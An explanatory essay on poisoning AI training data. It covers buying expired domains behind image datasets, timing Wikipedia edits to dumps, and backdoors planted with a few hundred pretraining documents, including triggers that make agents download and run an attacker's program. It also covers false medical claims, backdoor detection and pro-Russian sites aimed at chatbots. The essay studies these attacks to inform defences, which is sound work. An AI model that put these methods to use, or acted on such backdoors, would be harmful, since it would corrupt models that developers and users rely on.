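The holder of a domain name pays for a fixed period, and if she forgets to renew, the name goes back on sale. The buyer inherits whatever trust people still place in it, and criminals had already exploited the lapsed domains of defunct banks and software libraries. An encrypted connection doesn't protect the developer from this, because a security certificate shows only who controls the domain now. Carlini's team obtained valid certificates for the domains they bought, as any new owner can.

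They counted a domain as expired if none of four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, found a record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar listed it for sale, leaving out names that speculators already held. Then they ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed pictures per dollar and worked out what share of each dataset someone could control by spending $1,000. The last column below is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

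| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 controls, at least | Pictures that $1,000 controls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
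| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

More of the domains in older lists have generally expired, so a larger share of each list is for sale. But $1,000 buys control of only a few hundred faces in the oldest lists, compared with hundreds of thousands of pictures in the newest. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost less than $60 a year. That share was enough for some poisoning attacks in earlier experiments.

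A new list is vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain affects only those who download the pictures afterwards. To learn whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, the three that hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random. They logged every request for a year from August 2022, about 15 million a month. To exclude search crawlers and other visitors, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's listed pictures on the six domains, including some from each, and if those pictures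 made up at least half of its requests. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64. For a related dataset, Conceptual 12M, most downloaders requested pictures in the order of the published list. Because that order is random, they were very likely downloading the dataset.

More than 800 downloads passed the test. The researchers served only an error message, but they could have sent other content to all of these downloaders. The paper gives the period for this count as six months, although it also states that the server ran for twelve. The count misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or wanted only part of a list, as most users of the lists with billions of pictures do. On the other hand, the downloads did not necessarily all lead to trained models, and the log does not show how many did.

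The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M and checked every domain with more than ten pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who had replaced every picture with an advertisement. A stricter comparison found two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse for a while and re-encoded the pictures.

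LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had kept the original files. Stored numerical summaries of the pictures showed that 175 million of the 408 million had changed at least slightly within about five months. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 where the most pictures had changed, and found no evidence of a real attack. But the search covered only two datasets and ended in August 2022, and it could easily have missed a few subtly altered pictures among so many harmless changes.

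### A thousand copies of one photograph

An attacker who controls pictures but not captions cannot write a false caption, but he can choose which existing captions his picture appears with. Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 listed pictures whose captions mentioned apples and whose domains were for sale. They replaced all 1,000 with a single photograph unrelated to apples, but only in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy is shown the photograph 1,000 times, each time with a caption that mentions apples.

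They did this for ten photographs and ten kinds of object. In a second attack, they gave ten harmless pictures captions from entries that LAION had marked unsafe. The domains needed for each attack would have cost at most $1,000 in total. They then trained a single CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions.

The model gave 60 per cent of the targeted photographs the planted label. The second attack targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses the CLIP model to measure how close a picture is to a list of forbidden concepts. It wrongly flagged the harmless pictures more than 90 per cent of the time, though the paper's appendix gives the figure as 90 per cent.

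Each target required 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. That is a fortieth of the share that $60 would have bought, though the cheapest domains might not have had suitable captions. One training run contained all twenty attacks, so the poison made up about 0.005 per cent of the data. The test was small, with twenty targets and one model, and the effect was narrow, because each set of 1,000 replacements aimed to change the model's answer about one photograph. That would be enough for someone who wanted filters to suppress a news picture. A developer who removed duplicates before training would probably have deleted nearly all the copies, so a real attacker would have had to vary them.

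### A copy made on a timetable

An attacker cannot buy Wikipedia's domain, but almost anyone can change an article for a few minutes. When volunteers revert a bad edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time, so an edit made at a random moment is unlikely to survive into the next dump.

In 2022, Wikimedia started a new dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, at a pace that hardly changed between dumps, so the timing of one dump was a good guide to the next. Each dump took nearly a day, but Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Allowing for uncertainty in their measurements, they estimated an attacker's average error at up to an hour. In 18 months of edit history, 32 per cent of reversions took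 longer than an hour.

An attacker must edit an article early enough to get into the dump but late enough to leave volunteers little time to revert the change. The researchers estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits could get into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. This means that one well-timed edit to one article has, on average, about a one in fifteen chance of getting into the dump. The estimate is conservative because it counts an edit only if it would have come before the earliest moment when Wikimedia might have copied the article and survived until the latest such moment.

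*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* repeats the analysis for 35 other languages and finds 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates range from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. Some of the lowest estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, are not evidence of safety, because a sparse edit history contains few clues to when Wikimedia copied each article, and the strict calculation then counts most edits as failures.

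An attacker could not actually alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in a day, because Wikimedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the IP addresses of vandals. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight, although they expect that an attacker with records of more dumps could come close to it. They may have underestimated the risk to a single article, because they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could restore an edit each time a volunteer removed it. For ethical reasons they made no edits of their own, so they based the estimate on how quickly volunteers reverted other people's edits. A false statement written to look plausible might last longer.

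Later accounts have tended to omit these qualifications. The NSA's joint guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, gives 6.5 per cent as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, without mentioning the rate limits or the bans.

### What a strict hash check throws away

Publishing a hash of each picture and checking it on download stops split-view poisoning, because someone who buys a domain on the list cannot make a different picture with the same hash. The maintainer must hash the picture itself. LAION released one version of LAION-5B, its list of five billion pictures, with hashes of the addresses and captions. Those hashes would have matched no matter what picture the address served.

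The check also discards many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2018 files for Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost 62 per cent of the pictures still available and kept only a third of the original dataset.

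A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it gives similar images similar values. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Checking images against them would keep more of the dataset but offer little security, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had been released without hashes since they first posted the paper. The checks do stop the attack, as the reviewers said, but the figures for Conceptual Captions suggest that maintainers had a reason besides carelessness to omit them. When LAION added hashes to LAION-400M, it made their use optional. The researchers explain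 this by saying that many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

### What maintainers and download tools changed

By the time of the revised paper, six of the datasets came with published SHA-256 hashes (a standard type of cryptographic hash) of their pictures: the two Conceptual Captions collections, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also wrote an option for img2dataset that checks the hashes during a download. This mattered because about three quarters of the requests to their domains carried that program's built-in identifying label. The older face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub also had hashes but no such tool, and among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

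According to a copy of the program's instructions on GitHub, img2dataset calculates a SHA-256 hash of every picture by default but still compares it with a published hash only if the user supplies one and asks for the check. Development has also slowed. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, last checked the program in April 2025, nobody had changed its code since August 2024.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images. LAION compared these with the hashes it had already calculated because of the poisoning study, and found and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. The corrected list, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries. Users must state their affiliation before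 they can download it.

LAION states that the hashes prevent any previously unknown picture from entering a training set assembled from the list. This is true only for users who run the check, and even for them the check may miss some replaced pictures. The addresses come from web crawls up to September 2022, but LAION calculated the hashes in early 2023, after discarding the pictures it had first examined. The hashes therefore presumably match whatever the addresses served in 2023. If someone bought a domain and replaced its pictures between the crawl and the hashing, the check would accept the replacements. Re-LAION-5B contains no new addresses, so more of its domains will have lapsed each year, and the check becomes more necessary as the list ages.

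The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise maintainers to periodically download the items on their own lists again, verify that any changed data is clean, and remove or flag altered items. This is reasonable for a small dataset, but for LAION-400M it would have meant examining 175 million changed images after five months.

A simpler signal might be the date when a domain last changed owners, which Carlini's team used in their search for real attacks. A download program could skip pictures from any domain that had changed owners since the list was published, and still keep pictures that a legitimate site had merely resized. Nobody in these studies tested this as a defence. It would not catch an attacker who broke into a website instead of buying its domain, and public ownership records can be misleading, as the two lapsed registrations in Conceptual Captions showed.

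The list of hashes also has to be protected from tampering. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) notes that whoever runs a central register of hashes can silently rewrite it, and suggests recording them on a blockchain instead. It also proposes hashing each column of a table separately, so that a failed check shows where the change is. Carlini and colleagues preferred a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the logs that browsers use to catch false security certificates. If a maintainer gave one developer a different list from everyone else, the log would make it possible to notice. Under either system, resized pictures would still fail to match their hashes.

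### Random order, a day's wait, and Wikimedia's new exports

Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the page when Wikimedia copies it. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing of snapshots. In one, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would not know when to edit each one. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert a malicious edit, so a typical edit would be in place for $2.5/24$ of the copying period, and Wikimedia would copy about 90 per cent of the attacked articles without the malicious edit.

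The 10 per cent left exposed is not comparable with the 6.5 per cent estimated for dumps with no defence, because the first is an average and the second is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker could achieve. The two figures therefore do not show how much random order would help. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not use false accounts to restore the edit after each reversion.

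The second proposal is more thorough. Wikimedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The researchers estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia would have to ignore changes that anyone else made during that day, or an attacker could use the wait to delete good text. Even then, an attacker could target articles that few people watch or languages with few moderators. He could also make edits that look correct to a human reader, which no length of wait would reliably expose.

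Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt the system that produces the dumps, but for other reasons. The aims were to guarantee levels of service and retire the old exports, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The new exports draw on a table of current pages that Wikimedia updates every day (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025).

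In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish the new exports alongside the old ones and to stop the mid-month copies, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2* (2026). It deprecated some of the old files but kept the widely used file of current articles. A staff member answering a bug report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* confirmed that the database files accompanying the articles now come out only on the 1st, instead of on the 1st and the 20th.

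An attacker therefore has twelve chances a year instead of about twenty-four, but each dump remains the latest one for longer, and its date is still public. There is no mention of a random order or a holding period in these entries. The estimates from 2022 do not apply to the new exports, which may be easier or harder to time.

The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, which replace two weaker types, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A developer can use them to confirm that a file has not changed since Wikimedia made it, but not to detect malicious edits it already contained.

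Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial arm, offers a separate service that comes closer to what the researchers wanted. It supplies articles with a score for the risk that someone will revert an edit, the page's protection status and information about the editor. A developer could use this information to reject a doubtful edit and keep the previous version, in effect applying the holding period themselves. The service has free accounts, so price need not be an obstacle, but the developer has to decide which scores to act on.

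Many collectors read Wikipedia's live pages instead of the dumps, so a waiting period for dumps would not protect them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35 per cent of page views, and 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, to bots, though not all of these bots gather training data. The collectors' one advantage is that they publish no timetable that an attacker could use to time an edit.

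### Why neither defence works for a general crawl

Common Crawl, a public, petabyte-scale archive of web pages, also takes periodic copies, but Carlini and colleagues found no comparable defence for it. A hash check needs an original that somebody has examined, and a general crawl has none, so a malicious page would pass the check as easily as an honest one. A holding period needs someone who can undo malicious changes, as volunteers can on Wikipedia, but nobody else can undo changes on an attacker's own website. A large change between two visits is not a useful warning sign either, because honest owners also rewrite their pages.

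The researchers suggest that a developer could accept a caption only if many different websites attach it to the same picture. An attacker would then need many websites, just as a Sybil attacker needs many invented birdwatching clubs, but lapsed domains are cheap. The rule would also exclude everything that appears in only one place, including the birdwatcher's kestrel. An attacker who targets a general crawl therefore needs neither a timetable nor a lapsed domain, because he can write his own pages. The question is how few pages he needs.

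## A few hundred poisoned documents in language-model training

Researchers used to express how much poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker control up to 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the mostly public text from which a language model learns before its developers turn it into an assistant. A percentage makes large models look safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to contribute more of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested fixed numbers of documents instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to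 13 billion parameters.

### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The backdoor makes a model write gibberish whenever its input contains the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and a long run of random word fragments. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can usually be measured reliably only after further training.

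The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per parameter, a common estimate of the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random among the clean ones. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

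To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a 1 per cent chance of appearing. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally.

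Anthropic's published charts show some variation despite the term "near-constant". With 250 documents, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240, and the larger ones with rises of roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. Although 250 documents worked, the minimum may be lower, because nobody tested a number between 100 and 250. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

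### A fixed count is a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0035\%.$$

The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the same documents made up 0.00016 per cent of them, or one token in 620,000. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the attack had required a constant share of 0.0035 per cent.

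| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

At the poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model. The experiment is therefore evidence against the belief that a larger training set dilutes poison, at least for this backdoor. A larger training set gives the attacker more websites where he can plant documents, while the number he needs stays about the same. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 0.000004 per cent of the text, though nobody has shown that they would still be enough.

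Runs with half and twice the usual amount of training data support the same conclusion. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens in total.

A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on a million more pages about kestrels would not teach a model what should follow `<SUDO>`, so those pages would not counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

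This does not contradict the limits that Kearns and Li proved, because they concern average error, which a backdoor barely affects. For general damage, the share of bad data is still the usual measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction $\epsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. They found approximately

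$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where both $C$ and $a$ grew with model size. On this formula, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the training set grows. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything would thus still need a great deal of text.

### Other behaviours and larger models

Gibberish is a crude result, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

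Poisoning sometimes took more than a few hundred examples. In another test, Souly and colleagues trained saved copies of Pythia on only poisoned examples for a few steps. The copies learned the backdoor after four batches, or about 4,100 examples, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. Poisoned examples were less efficient when packed densely into a batch than when spread out. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, however many examples each update contains.

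The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 per cent across the same range of dataset sizes. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the formula

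$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches one. Under the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect, moving the required number from 20 to 90.

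Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will continue in larger models or extend to more harmful behaviours. The evidence above 13 billion parameters is mostly indirect. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors more easily than one with 1.5 billion, but that work fine-tuned models that had already been trained. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models with up to 24 billion parameters. Their developers put harmless triggers into the pretraining data and released the models so that others could study how such backdoors form and practise detecting them.

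### Whether later training removes the poison

Users rarely use a model straight from pretraining. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers and often also train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. The effects of poisoned web documents must persist through all of this training to reach users.

Zhang and colleagues studied survival first. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through the first two of these stages. At a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards: a gibberish backdoor, a backdoor that made the model repeat confidential text from its prompt, and a bias towards one side of certain comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson. The fourth attack, meant to make the model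 give harmful answers, did not measurably survive. The gibberish backdoor also survived at 0.001 per cent, which is a million tokens.

Souly and colleagues had less success at making a backdoor persist. Their poisoned Pythia model almost stopped switching to German after they trained it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent. The corrective examples stood in for safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can foresee those requests in general terms, but would have no reason to write examples against behaviour they did not expect. The test is therefore better evidence about backdoors that unlock harmful answers than about backdoors that cause unexpected behaviour.

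In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack than one that produces gibberish. Their poison taught models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. Their experiments supply new evidence that poison survives later training. They also cite Souly's study as evidence for this, although that study's own tests suggested the opposite.

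The backdoor survived every stage, including reinforcement learning, when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type innocently. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests containing such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for 10.5 per cent of requests. On requests without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command and performed about as well as unpoisoned ones.

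Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A model that issued the command in as few as 8 per cent of attempts could score 92.7 per cent on this measure. The measure is still a reasonable gauge of danger, because an agent handles many requests and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The result also required far more than a few hundred documents. Hu and colleagues' smallest dose, 0.0005 per cent of the data, was 2,500 documents, so 0.1 per cent would be about half a million. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 longer documents. At this dose, after the later training, the rare string made the model issue the command at least once on 1.4 per cent of requests. That figure is from a single run, and a dose twenty times larger gave only 0.8 per cent. The effect is real but weak at that scale,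 and nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can produce a dangerous agent.

Research has not settled whether the effects of poisoning persist more in larger models. In Hu's experiments, success with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which tested biased preferences, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, their models favoured the attacker's choice 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning on example answers, the bias was still 7.4 points in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, but only 2.6 points in the largest, with 1.3 billion. Both results may be correct, because Graf and colleagues used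 poison without a trigger and measured which of two answers a model assigned a higher probability.

### False medical claims

A false claim, unlike a backdoor, has to compete with true statements on the same subject. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced part of the Pile, a public training dataset, with false articles about vaccines written by a language model. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, raised the amount of harmful content in the trained model's answers by 4.8 per cent. The 2,000 articles required cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital choosing a model by its scores would not have detected the poisoning.

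Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is twenty times the 2,000 articles needed for 100 billion tokens, so they assumed that the attacker must keep his share of the training data constant. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied here, 2,000 articles would be enough. It may not apply, because a larger training set also contains more accurate writing about vaccines. The extra articles would add little to the attacker's costs, but he would have to get twenty times as many into the training data.

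The study also tested a defence that ignores where the training data came from. A program extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and flags the answer if any claim is missing from a knowledge graph, which is a database of relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. The defence caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages. Its F1 score, a combined measure of catching harm and avoiding false alarms, was 85.7 per cent, which implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. The check works whether a false claim came from an attacker or an honest mistake, but only in fields where somebody has compiled a reliable graph. It would also flag a true discovery that the graph does not yet contain.

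### Fine-tuning data and user feedback

Attackers can also target the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although nobody has studied closely how practical this would be. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests how vulnerable models are to poison in preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers. User ratings are another source of such data, and many come from people the developer cannot identify. Hilel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could give a model false knowledge that later appeared in its answers to other people. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend auditing these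 datasets and retesting the model's safety after each round of training. A record of which account cast each vote would help with the audit, though it would help less against a Sybil attack.

### What content filters catch

Souly's gibberish is the easiest kind of poison to filter out because it doesn't resemble normal writing. Developers already discard web pages that look like spam or gibberish, and some have a language model rewrite pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims they had planted. Zhang and colleagues likewise expected that poison written in fluent, plain English would pass most filters. Nobody tried to filter out the 250 documents in the experiment, which gave them an advantage that real poisoned documents would lack.

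Graf and colleagues also measured how often web pages with planted comments pass ordinary filters. They put short poisoned comments into copies of real pages and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the poisoned pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5 per cent passed all the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent of the same kind of page with its original comments. The filters removed most pages of either kind and barely distinguished between them.

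The researchers estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page, including pages that accept no comments, has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments, and fewer if he skipped pages without a comment form. But 250 comments would not be equivalent to 250 of the documents in Souly's study, because the test comments averaged 38 words and those documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

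A filter that recognises a particular poison must still remove most of it. Suppose that a backdoor fails with 100 documents, as it did in Souly's experiments. The filter then has to remove 60 per cent of the poison if an attacker gets 250 documents into the raw data, and 96 per cent if the attacker gets 2,500 in. False alarms matter less, since a developer with hundreds of millions of documents can throw away one in a thousand without reading them. Knowing what to look for is harder. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations, which are easier to spot. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught a model a behaviour that appeared nowhere in its training data, so a search for that behaviour would have found nothing.

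Graf and colleagues suggest that filters should also use some provenance information. A developer could separate readers' comments from the text of the site's owner, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare each page with earlier copies to find recent additions. The developer wouldn't need to know who wrote a comment, but would need to keep the structure and date of each page, which developers often lose when they reduce it to plain text.

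### What backdoor detectors find in a finished model

A developer who missed the poison in the data could still look for the backdoor in the model. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. The experience of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA launched in 2019, suggests that this advantage is hard to use. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers the detection of trojans, its term for backdoors, in image classifiers, language models and other systems. The teams inspected finished models because many organisations obtain models from suppliers who do not share the training data.

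The teams developed two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

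Language models make the search much harder. An image classifier usually has a short list of possible answers, so a detector can test each one as the attacker's target. A language model can produce any text, and its trigger can be any phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible triggers of three tokens. Search methods don't have to try them all, but there may be no fixed wording to recover, because a trigger can also be a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and the computation infeasible. Methods that worked on images also needed substantial changes before they worked on text.

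Detectors sometimes find triggers that no one planted. A classifier whose training pictures always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. The cause may not matter to a developer who only wants to repair the model, but a developer who wants to know whether a data supplier is malicious cannot tell from the detector's result alone, because careless collection can produce the same weakness as poisoning.

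Finding a backdoor does not remove it either. The methods Reese and colleagues tested reduced the threat but could leave part of it behind, so they call complete removal without harm to normal performance an unsolved problem. Hu and colleagues therefore put more trust in controls on what an agent may do, such as requiring a person to approve risky commands. These controls would stop a malicious download whatever triggered it, but they would not correct a false statement about a vaccine. The remaining remedy is to retrain the model without the poisoned documents, which requires the developer to know which ones they are.

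## Web pages planted to mislead models

In the experiments on poisoned language models, researchers put the poison directly into their own training data. Outside the laboratory, people who want to mislead a model publish a web page, which can reach the model in two ways. A crawler may copy the page into a training set, making it a training input that can affect only models trained afterwards, usually months later. A chatbot with web search may also fetch the page as a test input while answering a question, which can happen within hours of publication. Most of the pages planted so far contain false claims. Pages with hidden commands for the model are a separate attack.

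### One story on 150 websites

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that began to appear in April 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 Pravda sites in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). About 40 are in Russian and carry the names of Ukrainian cities and regions. About 70 target European countries, in languages from French to Irish, and the rest cover other continents or single subjects such as NATO. The network copies all its material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, so one story appears on many domains that look unrelated. Viginum, the French government agency that first identified the network, found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it.

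The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. The non-profit therefore suspected that the sites exist to influence language models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". The operators also target search engines. According to Ridl, a website that publishes analysis of Russia, Viginum documented links to the network being systematically added to Wikipedia articles.

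### Two audits with different answers

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question ("innocent"), a request for details that took the claim as true ("leading"), and an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards ("malign"). Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it, and the rest did neither. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact, although he had not banned it.

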